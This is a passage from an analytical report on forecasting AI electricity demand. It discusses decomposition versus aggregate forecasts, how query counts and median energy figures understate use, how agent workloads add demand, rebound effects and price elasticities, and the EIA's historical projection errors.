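AI electricity demand has the same structure, with rising use and falling energy per unit of compute, but these factors change much faster. Miles driven and deaths per mile usually change by a few per cent a year, so a modest error in either has little effect on the forecast. For 2025, a forecaster who correctly predicted the fifteenfold rise in AI work but expected energy per task to fall eightfold instead of tenfold would have forecast 88 per cent growth in electricity use instead of 50 per cent.

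### The economists' debate about totals and components

Economists have argued about a related question since at least 1960, when Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches asked whether aggregation is necessarily bad and presented calculations suggesting that it isn't. *On the questionable virtue of aggregation* (Zellner, 2009) recounts that Robert Solow pointed out that their position ran against "one of the deep-seated prejudices of the economics profession", its belief in disaggregation. The case for working with totals is that the equations for the components have their own errors, which can outweigh the benefit of the extra detail.

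Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, explain why theory doesn't settle whether to forecast a total directly or add up forecasts of its components. If forecasters knew the true process behind the data, adding up component forecasts would be more accurate than forecasting the total from its own past. In practice they have to estimate that process, and the direct forecast can be more accurate, especially if the components' weights and behaviour change more than the total's behaviour does. Earlier research on euro area inflation had found that adding up component forecasts did not necessarily improve accuracy a year ahead. According to an ECB (2011) working paper, forecasters generally accept that the choice is an empirical question.

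*Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate* (Hendry and Hubrich, 2011) proposes putting data on the components into a single equation for the total. For instance, a forecaster would predict next year's overall inflation from this year's food and energy prices, instead of forecasting those prices separately and adding them. Simulations and tests on US inflation support the approach. Hendry and Hubrich also find that a change in the underlying relationships just as the forecast begins makes every method less accurate but doesn't change which one is best.

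This debate is mainly about sums, but it also applies to identities that multiply factors, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. For AI, the combined approach would predict next year's electricity use from this year's total and accelerator shipments or token volumes, without forecasting shipments or tokens separately. However, estimating the equation's coefficients requires enough history, and the figures for AI-focused sites cover only a few years.

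### Which conditions AI demand meets

Whether the first premise holds depends on which factors the forecaster uses. Suppose a trend forecast of AI electricity in 2030 has a standard deviation of 0.5 in logarithms. For four independent, equally uncertain factors to give a smaller error, each must have a standard deviation below 0.25, which means being within about 28 per cent of the truth two-thirds of the time. Use-based factors are much less accurate than this. Oviedo and colleagues' estimates of energy per query typically differ from measurements of the same models by a factor of two, and the estimate of tokens per workday ranges from 7 to 30 million for one kind of work.

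Equipment-based factors do better for forecasts of the next year or two. Orders and memory supply limit the number of servers, and Smith and colleagues expect PUE at AI sites to change little. Utilisation and idle power remain poorly known, but physical limits bound them. Beyond the period covered by existing orders, server shipments become about as hard to forecast as electricity use.

A supply shortage can also make the total easier to forecast than factors such as the number of queries and the compute used per query. When memory production limits how many AI servers companies can install, providers that use more compute on each query have less left for other queries. A forecaster can then estimate the electricity those servers use without knowing how many queries they answer.

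While compute is in short supply, errors in queries and compute per query are negatively correlated, which helps a use-based forecast. Errors in efficiency and use may also offset each other, because greater efficiency makes computing cheaper, which tends to increase use. Errors have cancelled in some official energy forecasts. But if people adopt AI faster than expected, users, queries per user and demand for agents will probably all exceed their forecasts, and those errors will add up. No one has enough data to estimate these correlations, so treating them as zero is a guess. In the worked example, a correlation of only 0.3 nearly doubles the range that holds 90 per cent of forecasts.

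Equipment-based forecasts again have an advantage on the third premise, since servers, power and site overhead describe the same buildings. The user counts, token volumes and energy per query that companies publish often cover different periods, products and boundaries.

Most of the experiments that support splitting asked people to estimate quantities that already existed. Guessing wheat production required only facts about the present, but forecasting AI electricity use in 2030 also requires predicting how fast each factor will change. Armstrong's 12 series are a better comparison, though their factors probably changed much more slowly than AI's.

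AI forecasters could copy a check from Armstrong's study. The forecaster sets aside the latest years of data, forecasts them from the earlier years, and splits the total only if the factors turn out easier to predict than the total. Records of chip shipments and data centre electricity are long enough for a rough version of this check, but records of energy per query are not, because companies' own disclosures go back only to 2025.

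## What a count of queries leaves out

Even a perfect record of queries and energy per query would explain very little of AI's electricity use today. Spencer and colleagues assume ten billion queries a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide, at 1 Wh each. The 1 Wh figure is roughly three times the published ones, to allow for heavier work such as reasoning and images. The total is about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1 per cent of the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025.

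Much of the difference is unrelated to AI, since sites that do not focus on AI used 330 TWh. But AI-focused sites used 155 TWh, and the ten billion queries would account for only 2.4 per cent of that, or about 0.4 GW of an average 18 GW.

Work other than answering queries must account for the rest of the planned capacity, but Spencer and colleagues note that no company that publishes its energy per query has published how it will divide its planned capacity among uses.

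### A check on one company

OpenAI's disclosures allow a rough comparison of the two totals for one company. Its power capacity was 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW a year later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research (including training). The table assumes that capacity grew by a steady percentage through the year and that sites drew 70 per cent of capacity on average, the share EPRI uses.

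| Step | Calculation | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in mid-2025 | Steady growth from 0.6 to 1.9 GW | 1.07 GW |
| Average draw | 70% of capacity | 0.75 GW |
| Inference | Half of the draw | 0.37 GW |
| ChatGPT messages | 2.5 billion a day × 0.34 Wh ÷ 24 hours | 0.035 GW |

ChatGPT messages account for about 9 per cent of inference power and 5 per cent of total power. At 1 Wh per message, they would account for 28 per cent of inference power. The rest of the inference power must go to images, video, coding agents, other companies' software and spare machines.

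### Research, recommendations and idle machines

The research half is also larger than most people would guess from the size of a training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of the runs that produced released models with three companies' total spending on R&D compute.

| Company | Period | Research and development computing | Share spent on final training runs |
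|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from assumed chip speeds and rental prices, so the shares of spending have wide margins of error. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its video models. Experiments probably take a somewhat smaller share of electricity than of money, because chips used for experiments sit idle more often than chips in a final run, and idle chips draw less power.

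The difference still matters for estimates built on a single training run. Grok 4's final run used an estimated 0.31 TWh. If xAI's ratio was similar to OpenAI's, all the research and training behind it used about 3 TWh, nearly as much as ten billion queries a day would use in a year.

Other developers also spend heavily on training. According to press reports compiled by Epoch AI, Anthropic's projections for 2025 implied total expenses of about $9.7 billion, and it spent $4.1 billion on training its models. These budgets depend on what investors will fund and what competitors are doing, and only loosely on how many questions people ask. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh per message includes development, so it accounts more fully for a message's footprint today. But multiplying that figure by the number of future messages would assume that research grows at the same rate as chat.

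A lot of AI also runs without anyone asking for it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers had less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Smaller model makers, cloud customers, and models for audio, video, biology and robotics use part of the rest. Recommender systems also use part of it, and they choose the posts and advertisements in feeds such as Instagram's without anyone sending a query.

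Meta owned roughly 10 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and about half of its capacity went to recommendations, according to outside estimates from mid-2025. If electricity use was proportional to computing capacity, Meta's recommender systems alone used about 8 TWh a year, twice the IEA's figure for ten billion queries. This helps to reconcile Epoch AI's even split at OpenAI with Spencer and colleagues' view that inference now uses far more energy than training, because recommendations are also inference and most of that work happens outside the leading laboratories.

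Idle servers also use electricity. Idle time accounts for 35 per cent of the servers' electricity in the 2030 example above, compared with the 10 per cent that Google measured for its Gemini app. Operators install enough servers for the busiest hour, so a count of the year's queries is a poor guide to the idle share.

Video could account for part of the gap even with few requests, because each video uses much more energy than a text answer. For example, 100 million videos a day at 300 Wh each, a hypothetical but not extreme case, would use about 11 TWh a year, three times as much as the ten billion queries.

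### Why the median misleads

The errors so far come from activity that query counts leave out. Multiplying the number of queries by the median energy or compute per query also underestimates demand from the queries themselves when a few requests are very heavy.

The median energy per request can also stay the same while total energy use grows. Suppose that 90 of 100 requests are ordinary chat at 0.26 Wh each and ten are hard problems at 5.5 Wh each, for a total of 78 Wh. If the mix shifts to 80 chat requests and 20 hard problems, the total rises by two-thirds to 131 Wh, but the median is still 0.26 Wh. Google's report that its median prompt became 33 times more efficient in a year therefore does not show how much its total energy use changed.

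*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, by the Australian researchers Nathan Garland and Ryan Heneghan (November 2026), estimates the size of this error with a simulation. Their model first calculates the energy of a single request:

energy per request = server power × (input tokens × time per input token + output tokens × time per output token) × PUE × 1.31

The time per token depends on whichever is slower, the chips' calculations or their reads from memory. Oviedo and colleagues use the factor of 1.31 to allow for running a whole fleet. The model draws token counts at random for six types of request, from general chat to "deep problem solving", and repeats the calculation for four stand-in designs based on published open models.

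In the resulting mix, the median request uses 0.297 Wh and the mean is 0.797 Wh. The top 10 per cent of requests use 58 per cent of the energy, and the top 1 per cent use 23 per cent. Average energy per request ranges from 0.26 Wh for general chat to 5.46 Wh for deep problem solving.

The gap between mean and median contains most of the information about the heavy requests. If the logarithms of request energy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then

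mean = median × e^(s²/2)

Garland and Heneghan's mean and median imply that s is about 1.4. With that value, the formula for a normal distribution assigns 55 per cent of the energy to the top tenth of requests, close to the 58 per cent from the full simulation. A company that published its mean alongside its median would therefore let outsiders estimate how much energy its heaviest requests use, without revealing anything about individual customers.

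### From requests to a whole institution

The second part of the model produces the university estimates given earlier. To the messages that people send, it adds the calls that agents make:

agent calls = messages × agent workflows started per message × model calls per workflow

Multiplying visible messages by the median energy per request understates the university's inference electricity by a factor of about 3.4 at present and about 15 in the 2030 scenario. The model's published totals make it possible to split the error into its causes:

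| | 2026, current use | 2026, AI supplied by the university | 2030, heavy use of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls per message | 1.13 | 1.38 | 2.17 |
| Mean energy ÷ median energy in the reference mix | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Extra energy per call because the work is heavier | 1.12 | 1.53 | 2.57 |
| Total understatement | 3.4 | 5.7 | 15 |

Most of today's error comes from using a median, and anyone who knows the mean can correct it. The increase by 2030 comes entirely from agents, which make more calls and read more text per call. In the model, conversation falls from 87 to 20 per cent of the university's AI electricity, while agent workflows rise from 8 to 78 per cent.

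Garland and Heneghan assumed the inputs that matter most for these results. They had data on messages per person at a few universities and published speed tests for the hardware, and their calculated speeds were within a factor of two of 12 of the 13 tests they had set aside. But they assumed the mix of request types, the number of workflows and calls, and the amount of extra text that agents read, which ranges from 3,000 to 50,000 tokens. The model's median is close to the figures from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which is reassuring about short requests but doesn't test the long ones, which use most of the energy. Their 2030 scenario also holds efficiency at today's level. With an eightfold improvement, the university would use 36 MWh, about twice its present use, but the 15-fold error would remain because the median would fall too.

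Correcting for all this closes little of the gap in the IEA's calculation. Multiplying 0.297 Wh per message by 3.4 gives about 1 Wh, the allowance that Spencer and colleagues had already made. Multiplying by 15 instead gives 16 TWh a year at ten billion messages a day, about a tenth of what AI-focused sites used in 2025.

### When software sends the requests

A chatbot user sends a message and gets an answer, so one message is roughly one unit of work. An agent that receives an instruction may plan the job, search for documents, run tools and check its own results, with a new call to the model at each step. Spencer and colleagues estimate the chips' electricity use for several kinds of task:

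| Task | Electricity used by chips |
|---|---|
| Text answer, medium-sized model | 0.05 Wh |
| Text answer, large model | 0.31 Wh |
| Text answer, medium-sized model with reasoning | 7.6 Wh |
| Agent task, medium-sized model | 1.14 Wh |
| Agent task, medium-sized model with reasoning | 50 Wh |

Every row except the second describes the same model, so reasoning and agent steps together raise its energy use a thousandfold. The agent tasks involve only four to six calls, but without reasoning they use 23 times as much energy as a single answer, so each call uses four or five times as much as that answer. The IEA scaled the agent figures from token counts and took the text figures from a standard benchmark that doesn't reproduce an efficient commercial service, so the ratios are probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

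Agents also remove the limit that human reading speed places on demand. Someone who read chatbot answers at 250 words a minute for eight straight hours would get through about 160,000 tokens, which would take about 0.3 kWh to produce at the earlier estimate of 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. An agent can work unattended, and one person can run several at once.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. Across the company, the top 1 per cent of users ran agents for 71 hours a day in June, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock, according to Vaughan (2026).

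Spending shows the same growth. In mid-August the median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, put the figure at $2,400. The heaviest users reach $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The growth rate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* would multiply use by about 4,000 in a year, so it can't last long. But use per researcher quadrupled in about three months, and a forecast based on the number of users would have missed nearly all of that growth.

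These sums give only a rough estimate of electricity use. At $1 per million tokens, the price in the revised workday model, $2,400 buys 2.4 billion tokens. If all of them were cached input, which takes the least energy to process, they would use about 94 kWh a day, as much as the chat messages of 74,000 typical ChatGPT users. A higher average price would mean fewer tokens, but fresh input or output would use more energy per token.

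OpenAI's researchers are an extreme group, since they build the agents and don't pay list prices, but use is spreading beyond programmers. OpenAI reports that the number of individual non-developers using Codex, its coding agent, grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026.

### Ways to repair the count

Mytton rejects forecasts that multiply energy per query by growth in users, and relies on equipment and project-pipeline models instead. Planners who want to know which uses are driving demand still need some count of use, because those models can't show it.

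The smallest change is to add a factor for calls per prompt:

energy = users × prompts per user × calls per prompt × mean energy per call

A company could supply the new factor from its own records. Alone, it would correct only a factor of 2.17 in the 15-fold error in the 2030 scenario, because the calls also become more resource-intensive. It is also undefined for an agent that starts on a schedule or in response to an email, because there is no prompt.

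Counting tokens avoids that problem, since every call produces them whether a person or a program started it. The forecaster needs separate totals for output, fresh input and cached input, as the 50-fold range for Google's API showed earlier. Forecasters should also count the tokens companies can serve rather than those customers want. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to serve them grows three- to fourfold. At those rates, a forecast based on demand alone would soon exceed what companies can serve.

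Completed tasks are closer than queries to what customers pay for, but tasks have no standard size, and failed attempts use electricity too. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If each failure used as much energy as a success and the agent retried until it succeeded, a finished task would need, on average, more than twice the energy of one attempt.

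Modelling task types separately is the best of these options. The forecaster multiplies the number of tasks of each type by that type's mean energy and adds the results, so a shift towards heavier work raises the total even if the number of tasks stays the same. Garland and Heneghan found that a single mean for all calls accounts for 89 per cent of the university's electricity today but only 39 per cent in the 2030 scenario. Modelling types separately is hard because companies publish neither their task mix nor the mean energy of each type.

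All four repairs apply only to work that someone or something requests. A forecast of AI's total electricity use also needs terms for the rest:

AI electricity = sum over task types (tasks × mean energy per task) + research and training + AI that runs without a request + idle capacity

The idle term drops out if the mean energy per task already includes the energy used by spare machines, as Google's figure does. The other two terms have to come from records of equipment or spending. For 2025, ten billion queries a day would account for 3.6 of the 155 TWh used at AI-focused sites, so a forecast would depend almost entirely on the growth rate chosen for the other 151 TWh.

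## Rebound effects: how efficiency gains change use

How much people use AI depends partly on its price, which efficiency gains lower. A forecaster who expects each task to need half as much electricity therefore has to estimate how many more tasks people will run once each task costs less. Economists call this response rebound and measure it as the share of the expected energy saving that extra use cancels. If an efficiency gain should save 100 TWh but electricity use falls by only 70 TWh, the rebound is 30 per cent. When rebound exceeds 100 per cent, total energy use rises, an outcome known as backfire or the Jevons paradox.

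### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, describe several kinds of rebound. Direct rebound occurs when people use more of a service because it has become cheaper. For example, a company that pays half as much to translate a page may translate more pages. Indirect rebound occurs when people spend the savings on something else that uses energy, as when the owner of a more efficient car spends the fuel savings on a flight. Economy-wide rebound comes from wider changes in prices, production and industry. It is hard to measure and can be especially large for general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity.

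A forecast of AI's electricity use mainly needs to include the direct rebound effect, because much of the other rebound happens outside data centres. In one of Luccioni and colleagues' examples, AI planning saves fuel on each delivery but encourages people to order more often, so vans drive further in total, and the fuel they use belongs in a transport forecast.

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons described how better steam engines needed less coal for the same work, which made steam worth using in more places, and Britain's coal consumption rose. Around 1980 the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes applied similar reasoning to modern energy policy. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) recounts how Harry Saunders later worked out the conditions under which efficiency raises an economy's total energy use.

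For ordinary services in rich countries, such as heating and driving, reviews by Steve Sorrell and by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues found that direct rebound usually cancels only part of the saving. A driver whose car uses half as much fuel still has a limited number of places to go. But Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson found that British demand for lighting responded much more strongly to price in the nineteenth century, when artificial light was scarce and expensive, than it does now. AI could be at a similar early stage, in which case low rebound in modern heating would be a poor guide to rebound in AI.

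### The condition for backfire

Price elasticity is the percentage change in use that follows a 1 per cent change in price, given here as a positive number. Suppose a small efficiency gain cuts the energy needed per task by x per cent, and providers pass their savings on to customers. Then:

- price falls by (share of cost that the gain reduces) × x
- use rises by elasticity × share × x
- energy falls by x − (elasticity × share × x)

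The part of the saving that is lost is therefore

rebound ≈ elasticity × share of cost that the gain reduces

An efficiency gain causes backfire, a net rise in energy use, only if the elasticity of demand multiplied by the share of cost that the gain reduces exceeds one. If the gain reduces every cost in proportion, an elasticity above 1 is enough. If it reduces only the electricity bill, which is 12 per cent of the cost in the workday model, the elasticity has to exceed about 8.

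Hull and Sattath cite an elasticity of 1.2 from a study of demand for Amazon's cloud computing in 2013. If new chips do the same calculations with half the electricity and cost the same to buy, the price of a task falls by 6 per cent. At that elasticity, use rises by about 8 per cent (0.94 to the power −1.2 is 1.077), and energy use falls by 46 per cent instead of 50. Rebound is about 8 per cent, lower than the 14 per cent that the formula gives for a small gain, because the extra tasks also run on the efficient chips.

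Now suppose a better algorithm halves the compute each task needs. The provider needs half the servers, buildings and electricity, so the price halves. Use rises by 130 per cent (2 to the power 1.2 is 2.30), and energy rises by 15 per cent. The table repeats both calculations for other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Energy change if chips use half the electricity | Energy change if tasks need half the compute |
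|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −48% | −29% |
| 0.7 | −48% | −19% |
| 1.2 | −46% | +15% |
| 2.0 | −43% | +100% |

The type of efficiency gain therefore matters at least as much as the elasticity. Better cooling belongs in the middle column, and smaller models and better serving software belong in the right-hand one. A new generation of chips usually falls between the two because it offers more computation per dollar as well as per watt.

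### Elasticities from marketplace data

The best public evidence on language models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies through one connection. Researchers can see each model's price and how many tokens it processes. They can't measure the effect of price on use just by comparing cheap models with expensive ones, because expensive models are usually better and people use them more for that reason.

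In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated how token use responds to price by comparing companies that host the same model. Some open-source models have more than 20 hosts charging different prices. The researchers used 32,539 daily records of tokens and prices, and adjusted for each host's speed, delay and maximum input length. The estimated elasticity was 0.55 across different models and 1.08 within models. The strictest version, which also allowed for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, gave 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

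The elasticity of 1.11 probably doesn't apply to total use, where it would be enough for a slight backfire. A host that cuts its price by 10 per cent gains about 11 per cent more tokens, but many of those come from other hosts of the same model. If every host cut its price together, each would have fewer rivals to take customers from. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the response reflects a routing rule. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the paradox is unlikely in the short run. They leave the long run open because companies may take years to decide how much to use AI, and daily price differences can't capture those decisions.

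*State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2026), a study of OpenRouter's usage, plotted each model's total tokens against its price. A 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. This figure is close to useless as an estimate of rebound because the models also differ in capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost nearly 40 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, but handled about 9,000 times as many tokens because it was far more capable. Aubakirova and colleagues don't claim that price caused the differences in use, but they see signs of the Jevons paradox among cheap, capable models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which developers built into many products.

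*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives the newest estimates. It uses 11,004 weekly records from February 2024 to May 2026 to measure how a model version's share of OpenRouter's tokens varied with its price, after adjusting for benchmark scores, speed and other features. The median version had an elasticity of about 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues doubt their own figure. A company facing an elasticity below 1 could raise its price and earn more revenue from fewer customers at lower cost, so a profit-maximising company should not be in that position. Expensive versions probably have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Other methods gave price coefficients of 0.87 from changes in list prices, 1.39 to 1.87 from profit margins, and 1.62 to 2.05 from the relation between price and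 features. No clean price experiment exists to show which estimate is most accurate.

| Evidence | What the estimate covers | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Switching between hosts of one model | 1.08 to 1.11 |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Differences between models, no adjustment for quality | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Zhang and colleagues | A version's share of tokens | about 0.7, with other methods up to about 2 |
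| Cloud studies cited by Hull and Sattath | Rented computing of all kinds | 0.5, 0.63 to 0.94, and 1.2 |

A forecaster needs to know how all AI computing responds to a lasting fall in its price, and none of these estimates measures that. Estimates based on switching tend to be too high for this purpose, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to change supplier. Estimates over days or weeks tend to be too low. A range of 0.5 to 2 for the long-run response is a reasonable reading of the evidence. In the right-hand column of the earlier table, that range includes both a large energy saving and a doubling of energy use.

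### The argument over AI and the Jevons paradox

Many commentators treat backfire as settled. In *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, pointed to the Jevons paradox in June 2026 to explain why companies' AI bills keep growing while tokens get cheaper. The consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token consumption grew by 450 per cent. *Photons = Tokens* goes further and claims that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, so total energy use rises.

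Bain's figures would give an elasticity of about 2.5 if the price cut had caused all the growth, which it almost certainly didn't. OpenRouter is an extreme example of this problem. Its volume grew nearly 14,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Zhang and colleagues find that the average price paid fell by 17 per cent a year, or about 40 per cent over the period. Price alone could explain the growth only if the elasticity were about 19, ten times the highest estimates. New customers, better models and software agents must account for most of the growth.

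Capability seems to matter more than price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation improvement in benchmark capability multiplies a version's share of tokens by about fifteen. The price of a given level of capability and other features fell by 71 per cent a year, but the average price paid fell far more slowly because buyers kept moving to better models. Bain's analysts also found that companies upgrade instead of keeping the savings. Efficiency gains that let a company offer a better model at the old price still affect energy use, but a price elasticity does not measure that effect.

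Spending data can also be misleading. Rogelberg reports that spending on language models doubled in about half a year, citing an index from the firm Silicon Data. But according to Citadel Securities (2026), the index tracks the price and mix of tokens that people buy. If so, a doubling would mean that buyers had moved to more expensive tokens, and would not show how total spending or energy use had changed.

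Luccioni and colleagues make a broader case for rebound. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although each generation was more efficient. Data centres' energy use also rose while their overhead fell. These trends are consistent with backfire, but they would look the same if investors had decided to build more for other reasons. Luccioni and colleagues warn that Jevons' paradox explains less in a complex economy, where efficiency, growth and behaviour affect one another, and they cite Sorrell's criticism that it oversimplifies cause and effect.

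The strongest argument for backfire concerns uses that do not exist yet. An estimate based on today's customers can't include a company that will start running agents only when they cost a tenth as much. For this reason, Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, expects the elasticity of demand for inference to be above 1, but does not measure it. In a related mechanism in Zhang and colleagues' model, cheaper tokens lead developers to build more elaborate software, with longer reasoning and more tool calls.

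Budgets limit rebound. Rogelberg reports that Uber spent its whole AI budget in the first four months of 2026 and then capped monthly spending at $1,500 per employee. If every employee spends up to that cap, the company's elasticity is exactly 1, because it buys twice as many tokens when the price halves. A better algorithm would then leave its energy use unchanged, while a chip that saved only electricity would reduce it. As AI becomes a larger cost, more companies will probably set limits like this.

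### When chips are scarce

All of this assumes that providers can expand to meet demand, which the memory shortage currently prevents. If servers are already as busy as operators can keep them, a better algorithm lets the same machines complete more tasks while drawing about the same power, so energy use hardly changes, whatever the elasticity.

Suppose an algorithm halves the compute per task and providers lower the price until they can sell twice as many tasks. The price elasticity of demand determines how far the price must fall. If elasticity is constant at 1, the price halves and revenue stays the same. If it is higher, the price falls by less than half and revenue rises. If it is lower, the price falls by more than half and revenue drops.

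| Elasticity | Fall in price needed to sell twice as much | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 63% | −26% |
| 1.0 | 50% | none |
| 1.2 | 44% | +12% |
| 2.0 | 29% | +41% |

Providers have more reason to order servers when their revenue rises, so rebound affects electricity use through investment, after the time needed to order chips and build data centres. Providers may also have enough unmet demand to sell the extra output without cutting prices. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes such markets, which become more efficient per token but stay congested overall.

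The effect of more efficient hardware on electricity use depends on which input is scarce. If memory supply fixes the number of servers and each new one draws half the power, the new servers' electricity use halves. If grid connections are the limit, operators can install twice as many servers on the same connection, and electricity use stays the same. A forecaster has to know which limit applies in each region, and that may change within a few years.

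### What this means for forecasts

Multiplying separate forecasts of use and efficiency ignores the link between them, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of zero. A linked version, using changes in logarithms and writing g for growth as before, is:

g(energy) = g(demand at constant prices) − (1 − elasticity × share of cost) × g(efficiency)

The IEA-based figures for 2025 show how much the link matters. AI work rose about fifteenfold, energy per task fell tenfold, and electricity use rose by half. Suppose everything repeats the next year except that energy per task falls only fivefold, and that prices move in line with energy per task, so the share of cost is one.

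| Elasticity | Growth in work at constant prices | Growth in work with the slower efficiency gain | Electricity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate factors) | 15-fold | 15-fold | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.0-fold | 9.2-fold | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.95-fold | 6.5-fold | 1.3 |

The forecaster who keeps the factors separate predicts that electricity use will triple. With an elasticity of 1, slower efficiency gains don't change electricity use, and with 1.2 they reduce it, because tasks stay more expensive. The bottom row also implies that use would have shrunk slightly in 2025 at constant prices. That is hard to believe because the main providers tripled their users that year, so either the elasticity was lower or prices fell by less than energy per task.

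The trend in total electricity use already includes past rebound, but it becomes misleading when the response of AI use to efficiency gains changes. During a server shortage, algorithmic gains leave electricity use roughly constant. Once providers can buy as many servers as they want, each halving of compute per task would cut electricity use by 19 per cent if the elasticity is 0.7, or raise it by 15 per cent if it is 1.2. Forecasters cannot tell which will happen from a trend fitted to the shortage years. The response could also weaken as AI use matures, as it did for lighting.

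Economists can include the link between efficiency and use by letting a model calculate use from price and income. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model, which simulates energy markets and the wider economy over decades. Kim and colleagues choose how energy use per unit of computing changes over time, and the model calculates the amount of computing from income and the price of computing. In their baseline for the United States, efficiency stays fixed and AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. Changing the price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 changed electricity use by no more than 5 per cent. Raising the income elasticity (the percentage rise in use when income rises by 1 per cent) from 2.5 to 3.5 increased electricity use by about 150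 per cent by mid-century.

Kim and colleagues conclude that AI demand responds weakly to price. However, their price test holds efficiency fixed, so the price of computing changes little and the elasticity has little effect. The test shows that price-based policies would have limited effect under the model's assumptions, but it does not measure rebound. The assumed elasticities also come from research on internet services, Bitcoin and other service industries, and Kim and colleagues doubled the energy coefficient from the literature to match observed electricity use.

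In Kim and colleagues' scenario with rapid efficiency gains, computing efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, reaching about 35 times its 2023 level. AI's electricity use falls so low that they consider the result implausible. One likely reason for the low use is that the gains reduce the electricity needed for each calculation but not the much larger cost of chips and buildings, so computing hardly gets cheaper and demand barely responds.

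If prices instead fell in line with energy per calculation, electricity use would depend heavily on the elasticity. After a 35-fold efficiency gain, AI would use about a third as much electricity as with fixed efficiency if the elasticity were 0.7, and about twice as much if it were 1.2. A model of this effect would forecast the cost of chips, electricity and buildings separately, calculate the price and the resulting demand, and cap output at what the available servers can deliver each year.

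## How decomposed forecasts of national energy use have performed

Kim and colleagues' model of AI electricity is new, but economists have calculated national energy demand from income and prices since the 1970s, and many of their forecasts have now come due. Analysts usually check them with a short form of the Kaya identity:

energy use = gross domestic product (GDP) × energy intensity

Energy intensity is the energy an economy uses per unit of GDP.

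The best record comes from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which is separate from the IEA. It has published an *Annual Energy Outlook* almost every year since 1982, with a central projection that can reach two decades ahead.

### Small errors in the total, large errors in the factors

*The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2003) compares two decades of these outlooks with what happened. The table gives the average size of the errors, regardless of direction.

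| Years ahead | Total energy use | GDP | Energy intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 | About 2% | 3–7% | 3–7% |
| 10 or more | 3–8% | 10–20% | 10–20% |

Projections of total energy use 10 to 13 years ahead were off by about 4 per cent. The long-range projections of GDP were consistently too high and those of energy intensity consistently too low, each by more than 15 per cent. These errors largely offset each other, since multiplying a factor that is 15 per cent too high by one that is 15 per cent too low gives a total only about 2 per cent too low.

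Part of this cancellation comes from how EIA makes its projections. EIA takes a GDP forecast from an outside firm, calculates the energy that homes, businesses, industry and transport would use, and adds them up. Energy intensity is this total divided by GDP, not a separate forecast. If energy use rises by 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in GDP, a GDP forecast that is 15 per cent too high makes projected energy use 7 per cent too high and intensity 7 per cent too low, so about half of the GDP error disappears from the total.

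Other errors must have cancelled the rest. O'Neill and Desai suggest that EIA may have set energy prices too high, underestimated how much energy people use as they get richer, or expected too much from efficiency. They did not test which explanation was right.

The result counts against forecasting factors separately, because the forecast of the total was several times more accurate than that of either factor. Correcting only one factor can also make the forecast of the total worse. Someone who corrected the GDP figure but kept the old intensity would have forecast a total about 15 per cent too low. A linked model like EIA's avoids some of that error, because its energy figure falls when GDP does.

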